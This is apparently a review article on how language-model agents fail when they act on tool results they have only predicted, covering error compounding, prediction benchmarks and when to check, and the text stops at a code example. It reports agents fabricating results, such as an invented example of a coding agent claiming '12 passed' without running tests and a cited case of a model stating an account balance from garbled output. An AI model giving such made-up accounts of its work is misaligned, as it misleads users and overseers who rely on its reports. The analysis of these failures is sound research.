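# How language-model agents fail when they plan using their own predictions of tool outcomes

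## How an agent comes to act on a result it has only predicted

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task by having a large language model, a neural network that generates text, choose one action after another. Coding agents edit files and run tests, and web agents click through sites to find or buy things. The model produces only text, but some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request to run a shell command, click a button or query a database. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the environment's response, called the observation, which the model reads before choosing its next action. One failure peculiar to this arrangement is that the model proceeds on the result it expects from a tool without having seen the actual result.

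### The loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself; other code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list a directory. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model learns about the files it is changing only through this growing prompt, usually called the context.

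The basic agent loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, such as a report that it has added the file the user wanted. The loop does not check whether the file exists.

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a Google language model to alternate between written thoughts and actions, such as searching Wikipedia. After each action, the environment returned an observation. A thought changes the context but doesn't affect the outside world, so no observation follows it. Thoughts and observations both appear as text in the context, but only observations add outside information.

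Yao and colleagues designed ReAct, which lets a model look things up as it reasons, to reduce the invention of facts. They tested it on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and read 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. The sample is small, and ReAct answered fewer questions correctly overall (27.4% against 29.4%), partly because unhelpful searches disrupted its reasoning. In addition, 6% of ReAct's correct answers relied on something the model had made up.

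### Notation

Let *s* be the state of the environment before an action, including every file, installed package and open page. When the agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*), where *T* is the true transition. The agent receives only an observation *o*, a partial view of *s′* such as the printed output of a command or the visible part of a page. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version in which chance can also affect the next state, but the simple form is enough to state the problem.

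The predicted outcome, *ô*, is the model's own statement or assumption of what the tool call will return or change. An agent that has seen the actual outcome *o* chooses its next action from (*h*, *a*, *o*), where *h* is the history so far. An agent that has only predicted the outcome uses (*h*, *a*, *ô*) instead. The prediction does damage when *ô* differs from *o* in a way that changes the agent's choice. Expecting a test run to take two seconds when it takes three is harmless, but expecting the tests to pass when they fail can change what the agent does next.

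The component that produces *ô* acts as a world model, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and a proposed action. It can be a separate network trained for the purpose or the agent's own language model. Song and Cai (2026) argue in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* that language agents have an implicit world model in any case, because planning several steps requires some belief about what each step will do. A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each one starts from the previous one, and the horizon is the number of steps predicted before a real action. Errors can accumulate along a rollout because a wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next.

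### Three routes from prediction to action

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agent opens the file and finds the faulty line. Up to this point, everything it knows comes from observation. It then considers two possible repairs and, instead of testing them, writes out what it expects the tests to print after each. It predicts two failures for the first and "12 passed" for the second, so it applies the second. Next it saves a new test for the bug in a folder named `tests`, which it assumes exists. The project has no such folder, and the editing tool creates one without a warning. The agent then tells the user that the bug is fixed and reports "12 passed", although it has not run any tests.

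Imagining the two test outputs is **deliberate simulation**, which means predicting outcomes on purpose to choose between actions. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a web agent built around this method. For each candidate click, a language model describes how the page would change. In a second query, a model scores the imagined result as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong, and the system averages several such scores. The agent carries out the best-scoring action on the real site, reads the resulting page and repeats the process. The number of steps it simulates ahead is adjustable, but Gu and colleagues found that one step worked best.

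In this design a real observation soon replaces each prediction, so a wrong *ô* leads to one bad choice, which may be irreversible. The risk is greater when imagined results stay in the record. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides at each step whether to apply an action to the real environment or to a simulator. Both kinds of outcome are added to one history, each labeled with its source, and the model has to use the label to tell real results from imagined ones. The date-fixing agent failed to make this distinction when it took a figure from an imagined test run and later reported it as real.

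Saving the new test in `tests` was an **unchecked assumption**: the agent acted as if something were true of the environment without having observed it. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, give this a formal definition for coding agents. Every action takes certain preconditions for granted, facts that must hold for it to work. Call the set of them *φ*(*a*). Then

*H*(*a*, *s*) = { *p* in *φ*(*a*) : *p* is false in *s* },

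and the tool call is faulty if *H*(*a*, *s*) contains anything at all. One of their examples is an agent that imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. Another agent looks for `textual.src` where the folders run the other way round, `src/textual`. The definition covers only assumptions that turn out false. An agent that guesses a folder's name correctly has taken the same risk, and *H* is empty.

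When an agent acts on a false precondition, the tool often returns an error and the agent can try again. In the date example, the editing tool created the folder instead, so the mistake produced no error. False assumptions about an action's effects can also go unnoticed. Song and Cai describe an agent that issues a command to open a door, assumes the door is open, and keeps planning its route through the next room while the door stays shut. Such a belief is harder to correct after a silent failure, in which a tool call fails or returns incomplete data without an error message.

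The report of "12 passed" is an **invented result**, a tool result that the agent states as fact although no tool returned it. It differs from an assumption in that the agent asserts it to someone. *Agent-Diff*, a 2026 benchmark of agents on business software, makes the same distinction. Its error categories separate guessing without checking from asserting invented information as truth, and they include claims to have performed an action that is not in the record.

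Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a teaching example, shows how a model comes to act on a result it has only predicted. The prompt explains that a line beginning "Observation:" follows each action. When asked about the weather in London, the model writes a proper request to the weather tool, then continues with its own observation (partly cloudy, 12°C) and a final answer based on it, before any tool has run. The usual fix is a stop sequence, a string at which generation halts so that the harness can run the tool and insert the real result. LangChain, a software library for building agents, adds one by default for this older style of prompt to avoid such hallucinations.

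Harness design therefore matters as much as the model. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied agents in a harness that set no stop sequence and gave priority to any line marked as the final answer. When a model wrote an action and a final answer together, the episode ended before the action ran, and the user received the model's predicted result instead of a real one. Interfaces such as Anthropic's keep tool calls and tool results in separate blocks, and the developer's code fills in the results for tools that run on the developer's side, so the model's own text can't be mistaken for an observation in the middle of the loop. The closing message to the user is still free text, however, and can include a predicted result such as "12 passed".

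A tool can also run and return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bank's system that responds to a request for an account balance with a success status and a few garbled characters. The model then tells the customer that the balance is $4,182.30.

### Why agents predict at all

Checking a real result takes time, because every tool call adds at least one round trip between the model and the outside code. In *ObsSpec*, Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that agents working in a command-line terminal spent 47.1% of their running time waiting for commands to finish. They trained a small world model to guess each output while the command was still running, so that the agent could start on its next action early. A guess took 0.10 seconds on average, compared with 1.69 seconds for a command. Of 47,762 guesses, 66.4%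 matched the real output exactly.

Prediction works best when the answer is already in the context, and much less well when the agent runs code to find something out. The output of commands that print a file's contents was predictable 80% of the time, often because the agent had created or read the file earlier. For commands that ran Python programs the figure was 48.5%, and the output of `date`, which prints the current time, was almost impossible to guess. Montgomery and colleagues can tolerate these errors because their system discards any work based on a wrong prediction. It does this by comparing *ô* with *o* as soon as the real output arrives, whereas the date-fixing agent never compared the two.

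On the web, exploring by real clicks is slower still. Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that searches by trying actions on the site and backing up when the results are poor. On shopping tasks, the searching agent averaged 786 seconds per task, WebDreamer 179, and an agent that neither searched nor predicted outcomes 88. To back up, the searching agent reset a copy of the site and replayed its earlier steps, which is impossible with a live shop. Some actions on a live site, such as placing an order, cannot be undone. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket, where a person would have foreseen the loss of money and stopped.

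These are good reasons for deliberate simulation, but they do less to explain the other two routes. Listing a folder is quick and harmless, so simulating it saves little. The model in the London example continued a text in the most plausible way, as language models are built to do, and saved no meaningful time by doing so.

### Planning blind and planning with open eyes

Control theory distinguishes open-loop planning, which fixes a sequence of actions in advance, from closed-loop planning, in which later actions depend on what the agent finds. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, a 2026 paper on planning under uncertainty, illustrates the difference with a short route where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. An open-loop planner compares "enter, then left" with "enter, then right". If both passages are equally likely to be blocked, each plan fails half the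 time, and a long detour may look better than either. A closed-loop planner can consider "enter, look, then take whichever passage is open", which always works.

Some language agents act one step at a time, while others write out the whole plan at the start. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) takes the first approach, allowing robots exactly one tool call per turn, followed by a new observation, on the grounds that the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a nine-room maze and in simulated household tasks. Its conservative agents planned only over what they had seen. Its aggressive agents filled every gap with an assumed fact, planned all the way to the goal and replanned only when the environment rejected an action.

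The aggressive and conservative agents reached the goal about equally often. The aggressive agents had many more failed attempts, and without useful background knowledge of the maze they saved few model calls. When given statistics on the layout, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents. They also tended to treat such statistics almost as facts. That did little harm in this experiment because the statistics were accurate and a rejected move exposed a wrong guess at once, but ordinary software does not always reveal errors immediately.

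### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers can derive how errors grow along a rollout from assumptions about how one step's error affects the next, but those assumptions may not hold for real agents. Prediction tests compare the predicted outcome *ô* directly with the actual outcome *o*. Chae and colleagues, for example, gave models a web page and an action and asked which of two pages would follow. These tests measure accuracy, but not whether the errors would have changed any decision. In controlled comparisons, researchers check this by running agents on the same tasks with and without predicted outcomes. Qian and colleagues did so by hiding a simulator from the agent, offering it, or forcing the agent to use it.

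Recorded runs show how often mistakes occur when nobody is trying to cause them. Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent, but they found candidate mistakes through error messages, so their count misses assumptions that failed without producing one. Fault experiments cause tool failures deliberately. Sethi and colleagues made every tool call return something unusable, which shows how a model reacts to a broken tool but not how often tools break. Incidents and bug reports establish that these failures reach real users, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they do not include the runs that went well.

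## What theory says about errors in predicted steps

### The chance of at least one error

The simplest calculation treats every predicted step as a separate chance to go wrong. If each step is wrong with probability *ε*, all *H* steps of a rollout are right with probability (1 − *ε*)^*H*, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*H*.

With an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, over 20 steps and about 64% over 50 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to calculate how long a task a model can finish. A model with step accuracy *p* completes half its attempts at tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so a very small improvement on a one-step test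 can make a large difference over a long rollout.

This derivation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from one. Real agents can break all three assumptions, but the formula is exact even without independence if *ε* is the chance of an error when every earlier step was right, because nothing after the first error can change whether one occurred. Dependence does change the expected number of errors. Suppose the rate is 2% after a clean history but jumps to 20% after any mistake, as it might for an agent that believes a closed door is open. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one error is still 33%, but the average number of errors rises from 0.4 to 1.0. Rollouts with at least one error then contain about three on average, compared with 1.2 if errors were independent.

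Song and Cai accordingly treat the formula as a reference case, not a general bound. In their tests, which relied mostly on a simulated agent, the error rate rose from 24% at the first step to 39% at the tenth. This could mean that earlier errors cause later ones, or only that later steps are harder. Sinha and colleagues separated the two explanations with a deliberately simple task, in which a model looked up numbers in a list in its prompt and kept a running total. They rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors.

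Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not. This is encouraging for agents built on such models, though it may not carry over to false assumptions about an environment. In the adding task, the prompt contained everything the model needed, whereas an agent that has never listed a folder cannot work out by reasoning alone whether it exists.

It is unsettled whether real agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains agents' lower success on longer tasks by a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later concluded that the failure rate declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the question can't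 be settled by plotting success against task length. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail early on the hard ones, and the attempts still going are mostly at easy ones. The overall failure rate then appears to fall even if it is constant within every task.

Zhao learns more by looking at repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on a task twice as long. In public data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, the equivalent task is less than twice as long for five leading models, which suggests that the failure rate rises within a task. This inference rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in another METR release the result depends on the source of the human completion times.

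### Predictions built on predictions

Counting errors ignores their size. A different calculation tracks the distance between the predicted state and the real one. Let *ε* now stand for the largest error that one prediction adds when it starts from the true state. Let *L* be the predictor's sensitivity: if two starting states differ slightly, the predicted next states differ by at most *L* times as much. At each step the predictor stretches the error it inherits and adds a new one:

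new error ≤ *L* × old error + *ε*.

A rollout that starts from a fully known state has no error to inherit, so after *H* steps the error is at most *ε* + *Lε* + *L*²*ε* and so on, which sums to

*ε*(*L*^*H* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

With *L* = 1.2 and *H* = 10, 1.2^10 is about 6.2 and the bound is about 26*ε*. After twenty steps, it is about 187*ε*. If *L* is 1, errors add without growing and reach 10*ε* after ten steps. If *L* is 0.8, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total never exceeds 5*ε*. Long-range accuracy therefore depends on sensitivity as well as one-step accuracy. Asadi and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn by trial and error with the help of a predictive model.

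The bound describes the worst case, so it can be a poor guide to typical errors. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), Song and Cai derived it for networks of agents and tools, then tested predictors on seven artificial network shapes. The shape with the smallest estimated amplification factor (8.7) had the largest median error after 32 steps, and the shape with the largest factor (224.9) had the smallest median error.

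The theory is even harder to apply when an agent predicts text. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines sensitivity as a ratio of distances, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two terminal outputs. The names `env` and `Env` differ in one letter, yet an import that works with one fails with the other. Any value of *L* large enough to cover this case would make the bound too loose to be useful. Conversely, two error messages with no words in common may require the same fix. Some errors also have no effect on the next prediction. For example, an agent may mispredict the layout of a login page and still correctly predict the page that follows it.

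The general pattern carries over to language agents. Errors can multiply until a real observation corrects whatever part of the state it reveals. WebDreamer, which did best with one-step simulation, gets such a correction after every click.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Deliberate simulation has a further problem even if the predictor is right on average. An action can score highly because it is good or because its predicted value happened to be too high, and picking the highest score favours both. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the estimated value of the chosen option is therefore too high on average.

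Suppose an agent compares several clicks, each with a true value of 0.5, and its scores contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution averages 0.85, so with three candidates the winning score is too high by 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.17, on average. With ten candidates, the average maximum is 1.54 and the overestimate rises to 0.31, so the agent expects 0.81 from a click still worth 0.5.

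Real differences between the options reduce the effect. When three options lie one standard deviation (0.2 here) apart, the overestimate falls to about 0.11 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their simulation results. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.04 and 92%.

When the candidate actions are equally good, scoring errors can make the chosen action turn out worse than predicted, but they can't make the agent miss a better one. Errors do more harm when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose the agent scores one familiar click, worth 0.6, without error, and nine unfamiliar clicks, each worth 0.5, with the same noise as before. At least one of the nine will score above 0.6 about 96% of the time, so the agent almost always passes over the best action. Averaging several scores, as WebDreamer does,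 reduces scoring noise, but it doesn't help if all the scores are based on the same wrongly predicted page.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulling harder when the estimate is noisier. If the true values of unfamiliar clicks usually vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the right weight on a score's deviation from 0.5 is 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.2. A score of 0.81 then shrinks to 0.56, and an unfamiliar click has to score above 1.0 to displace the familiar one, which happens in only about 5% of cases. But the agent can do this only if it knows how noisy its predictions are. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the best correction also depends on its purpose, because finding the best option and estimating its value are separate problems. An agent faces both when it chooses a click and then has to decide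 whether to trust it.

Reinforcement learning has a related failure. In a method called Dyna, an agent estimates how good each action is in each state, and updates its estimates from both real and simulated experience. Each update moves an estimate towards the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. If the simulator produces a next state that cannot occur, real experience has never corrected the action values stored for it. Those values are arbitrary, and taking the highest favours overestimates. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call them hallucinated values. In a test environment built to expose the problem, existing versions of Dyna failed when the simulator was imperfect. A version that simulated backwards from observed states, and so never relied on the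 value of an imagined state, did not fail. The same pattern appeared in three standard environments.

A web agent can make a similar mistake if it predicts a page with a "refund" button that the site doesn't have and gives that page a high score. Dyna stores the false value and can spread it to other states, whereas WebDreamer uses each score for only one decision.

### Accurate predictions and good decisions

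If every estimated value is within *δ* of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2*δ* worse than the best one, because the best action may be underestimated by *δ* and the chosen one overestimated by *δ*. This guarantee depends on errors in the value of an action, but prediction tests usually measure how much of the next state a model gets right. A predictor may reproduce 99 lines of test output correctly and miss the one that reports a failure, while getting every timestamp wrong may not affect any decision. In one of Song and Cai's tests with a live model, adding a separate predictor cut the share of wrongly predicted states from 17.6% to 3.5%, but the agent completed every task with or without it.

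Planning can get worse even as predictions become more accurate. LeWorldModel is a small visual world model that predicts a compressed version of the next image. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), Singh reproduced its results in a simple environment where a dot has to move around two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, using the same planner and the same 50 episodes for each. The error figures below are relative to a guess that nothing moves, so lower is better. A goal 25 or 100 frames away is a position from that many frames later in a recorded run.

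| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goals reached, 25 frames away | 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original authors' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

At short range, success rose with accuracy, although 50 episodes are too few to establish that the differences are real. At long range, the least accurate checkpoint did much better than the other two. With 50 steps allowed, the planner travelled too far when using the two more accurate checkpoints and finished farther from the goal, on average, than random movement did. Singh suggests that a sharper model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but did not test this.

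The result is only a counterexample to choosing a world model by one-step accuracy alone. It comes from three checkpoints of a visual model, with no repeated training runs. The two accurate checkpoints also took in three frames at a time, while the inaccurate one took in a single frame, so accuracy may not explain the result. The result also does not show that language agents would plan better with worse predictions.

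### What no predictor can know

Any predictor would make some errors, partly because some of the state is hidden. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that an agent generally cannot see the true state and has to act on beliefs about it. For example, two shop pages may look identical even though one shop has just sold its last item. A predictor that receives the same input in both cases cannot tell them apart. If the item is in stock 90% of the time when the page looks like this, no forecast based on that page can be right more than 90% of the time.

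Randomness also limits how accurate predictions can be. A predictor can't learn to predict booking references that a site generates at random. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes randomness in the environment from the model's own uncertainty. More training data can reduce the model's uncertainty but not the randomness.

Even when nothing is hidden or random, no predictor can always tell within a second whether a program will run for more than a minute. A programmer could make any such predictor wrong by writing a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the forecast, stopping at once if the forecast is "long" and idling for two minutes if it is "short". Everyday programs are not written to defeat predictors, and past runs often give a fair estimate. But an agent that has just changed a program may have no way to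 learn how long it takes except to run it.

### When to check

Since some risk of error always remains, the agent has to decide when a real observation is worth its price. Let *p* be the probability that a prediction is wrong in a way that matters, *D* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of checking. Acting without a check has an expected cost of *pD*, and a reliable check costs *c*, so the agent should check when

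*pD* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*D*.

If listing a folder takes one second and a wrong guess wastes five minutes, the check is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 1 in 300. If a test suite takes 20 minutes and a mistake takes 30 minutes to repair, running the suite is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above two in three. For a non-refundable $400 ticket and a five-cent check, the threshold is 1 in 8,000. If a check catches only a fraction *q* of errors, it is worthwhile when *pqD* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of error, *D* is the time or money an error wastes, and *c* is the time or money the check takes.

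In Song and Cai's mostly simulated experiments, correcting the agent at every step raised costs, and switching correction off lowered the success rate.

Estimating *p* is the hard part in practice. A predictor's average error rate understates *p* when the agent chose an action because its predicted outcome looked best, since choosing that way favours actions whose outcomes were overestimated. The loss *D* grows with the number of later steps that depend on the unchecked result, so a check early in a long plan can prevent more loss than the same check near the end.

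## Tests of whether models can predict what an action will do

Prediction tests compare a model's predicted outcome with the real one. They are a starting point for estimating *p*, the chance that a prediction is wrong in a way that matters.

### Early tests on web pages

Chae and colleagues ran an early test of this kind before building their own web agent. They recorded people carrying out 100 tasks on WebArena, a benchmark with working replicas of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. For each task, they showed a model a page, the action the person took there and two possible next pages. One was the true next page, and the other was the page from the same session with the most similar text. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the true page 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. People did far better.

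Chae and colleagues' conclusion that these models had no world model is stronger than the test supports. In the sample question they print, the action is a click on "Add to Wish List" for a packet of tea, and both candidate pages have the title "My Wish List". A model that correctly predicts a wish list still has to choose between two long lists of page elements that differ in small details. It may fail because it misreads those lists, even if it can predict what the button does.

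The test used a two-way question because freely written predictions are hard to grade. In a further test on the same 100 cases, models wrote out their predictions, and GPT-4o counted how many sentences of the true description each prediction covered. GPT-4o's own predictions covered 34%. Those of a much smaller model, trained on about 14,000 recorded web steps to serve as the agent's world model, covered 43%. A prediction that omits a detail isn't necessarily wrong, but an agent choosing between clicks may need that detail.

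A second experiment measured how much knowing the outcomes of actions helps a model choose among them. GPT-4o received a page and ten candidate actions, one of which was correct. It picked the correct action 53% of the time from the page alone and 73% of the time when it also received the page that each action would lead to. Because these pages were real rather than predicted, the 20-point gain is roughly the most that better prediction could add in this setting.

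Chae and colleagues also sorted 50 wrong predictions by hand. These came from their small trained model, not from GPT-4o.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content that would not exist | 42% | The model predicts a product page that lists a BMW 740i collector's hoodie, which the real page does not offer |
| Misunderstood page elements | 26% | The agent types a new search without clearing the old text, and the model still predicts the right search results |
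| Statements too general to use | 24% | The model predicts a "comprehensive layout of various order-related functionalities" |
| Other | 8% | The model describes a page several steps further on |

The shares describe the mix of errors, not how often the model made them, and 50 cases from one 2024 model can't establish the mix for current systems. The categories are still useful because the errors affect planning in different ways. An invented product can lead the agent to make a useless click. The search-box prediction relies on a false precondition, since it would have been right if the box had been empty. The vague statement is true, but it would fit almost any click on an order page, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

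### Short-range and long-range prediction

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two-page test with steps from WebArena and from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored close to chance in the earlier study, got 81% right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 86%, and the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-VL-72B 77%.

A gap of that size for the same model suggests that the result depends heavily on how the test is set up. Mei and colleagues left out the first and last steps of each session. As they define the task, the model also receives the agent's stated reason for the action, which may hint at the result. Neither group isolated the cause of the gap, so the near-chance figure is weak evidence about how well the models of 2024 could predict outcomes. Recognising the right page out of two is also easier than writing it, so the 86% score doesn't imply an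 error rate of 14% per predicted step.

To test longer-range prediction, Mei and colleagues gave the models a task and its first screen and asked for a complete plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether each plan agreed with a procedure from a tutorial for that website or program. Only 50% to 65% of the plans did, compared with 85% to 95% when the models could consult retrieved tutorials.

Mei and colleagues read the low scores as a failure to simulate over long horizons. An explanation that fits at least as well is that the models lacked facts about particular software and could keep steps in order once they had those facts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to put a screenshot where the user's cursor is in a document. Working from general knowledge, it loses the cursor position and gets stuck, whereas the tutorial points it to the "Insert Image" command.

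The plan test has weaknesses under either reading. Models have to list actions rather than predict their outcomes, and the judge may reject a workable plan that differs from the tutorial. The reference procedures came from tutorials, so retrieval partly supplied the answers. Every score is a multiple of five, which would fit a sample of only 20 tasks.

Mei and colleagues' last probe tested whether models could recognise progress towards a goal. Given two short sequences of screens, one from a successful run and one from a failed run, the models picked the more promising sequence 84% to 87% of the time. They judged these real screens about as accurately as they recognised the next screen. An agent that plans by simulation has to judge screens it has predicted, which this probe did not test.

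### Before and after training

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write the environment's next response, rather than choose from supplied answers, and to say whether the task was complete. A prediction counted as correct only if both parts exactly matched what actually happened. All five environments communicate in text. Three have fixed rules and a limited set of possible states: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (school science experiments) and TextWorld (text adventures). The other two, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to online services), are open-ended.

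| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of seven untrained models. Exact matching counts a correct description of a room as wrong if the wording differs. That probably explains part of the improvement when models were given three examples, since examples can show the expected wording but not what is in a new room. It also means that the zeros for StableToolBench overstate the problem. By a looser measure based on shared words, the trained model scored 79 there, but untrained models stayed below 15.

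The trained model achieved its near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld with a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. An agent predicting the result of its own action has no such description. In environments with fixed rules, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs, while accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 examples.

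To test longer rollouts, Li and colleagues let agents work through whole tasks inside the trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment, so a ratio of 1 means that the agents succeeded as often with predicted outcomes as with real ones. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

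The loss in WebShop came mainly from predicting search results, since a model can simulate how a search page works without having data on what the shop stocks. Li and colleagues removed most of the drift by starting the rollout from real search results, which raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio also depended on which model was acting. Li and colleagues trained the world model on runs by GPT-4o. The weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose actions strayed further from those runs, had a ratio of only 0.16 in WebShop. That ratio is noisy because GPT-4o-mini succeeded in just 6% of real WebShop tasks. Still, a predictor trained on sensible actions may be least reliable as a safeguard when an agent is about to do something unusual.

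### Predictions about real tools

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests models on tools that agents use at work. Its benchmark, AgentWorldBench, contains 2,170 steps from real agent runs in seven settings: terminals, software projects, web search, general tool calls, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. A model reads the history and the next action, then predicts the resulting observation. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real observation and rates it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The average of these ratings gives a score out of 100.

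The best score was 58.7, from a large model that the Qwen team trained specifically for prediction. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without that training. Special training helped a smaller model much more, raising its score from 47.7 to 56.4. These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions.

Web search was the hardest setting for every model. The best score there was 37.8, compared with 59.2 for terminals, 68.5 for software projects and about 70 for general tool calls and desktop computers. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities, and format and consistency were the strongest. A typical prediction therefore looks like real tool output but contains wrong facts, which is a problem if an agent later mistakes it for an observation.

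The judge requires an exact match for computed results and for files whose contents follow from earlier steps, but it accepts a plausible guess for files that were already on the machine and for the versions of installed software. This leniency is fair to a simulator, which cannot know these details. However, the benchmark would not penalize an agent for making a plausible guess about an existing configuration file, even though this kind of unchecked assumption causes failures.

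Some predictions require a long chain of correct inferences. In one example from the Qwen team, an agent fetches a page from a server on its own machine and passes the result to a program that formats data. The model reasoned that Node.js was not installed, so the server had never started and nothing was listening for requests. It predicted that the fetch command would fail without a message, because an option silenced errors, and that the formatting program would then give an error about the empty input. Every inference was correct, but a mistake in any of them could have changed the prediction.

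Other predictions are hard because the relevant fact doesn't appear in any earlier output. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of deleting `report.txt`, which prints nothing. To predict the missing-file error when the agent tries to read the file many steps later, the model has to work out that the file is gone when the deletion happens and remember it. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the full state of a realistic environment may not fit in a prompt, so the fact that decides the outcome can also be missing because whoever prepared the prompt left it out.

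The Qwen team also checked predictions that an agent made unprompted. They searched its reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, for steps where it stated what the environment would do next. These predictions matched what happened 69.9% of the time before training on next-state prediction and 78.3% of the time after.

Those two numbers mean that between two and three in ten predictions were wrong, which is probably the closest available estimate of the error rate for predictions an agent makes in ordinary work. They come from one mid-sized model and exclude assumptions the agent acted on without stating them.

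In one of the tasks, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server Postfix kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that Postfix would decide where to route a message before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it predicted the correct order, added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients and passed the task's tests.

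### Predicting what a program prints

Code allows a cleaner test because a program's text and input fully determine its output if it uses no randomness and reads no other data. A wrong prediction therefore can't be blamed on hidden state. The following program, shortened and with its variables renamed, comes from the benchmark in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026).

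```
a = b = total = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
        a, b = 1, a + b
    else:
        a, b = b, a + 1
    total = total + b
print(total)
```

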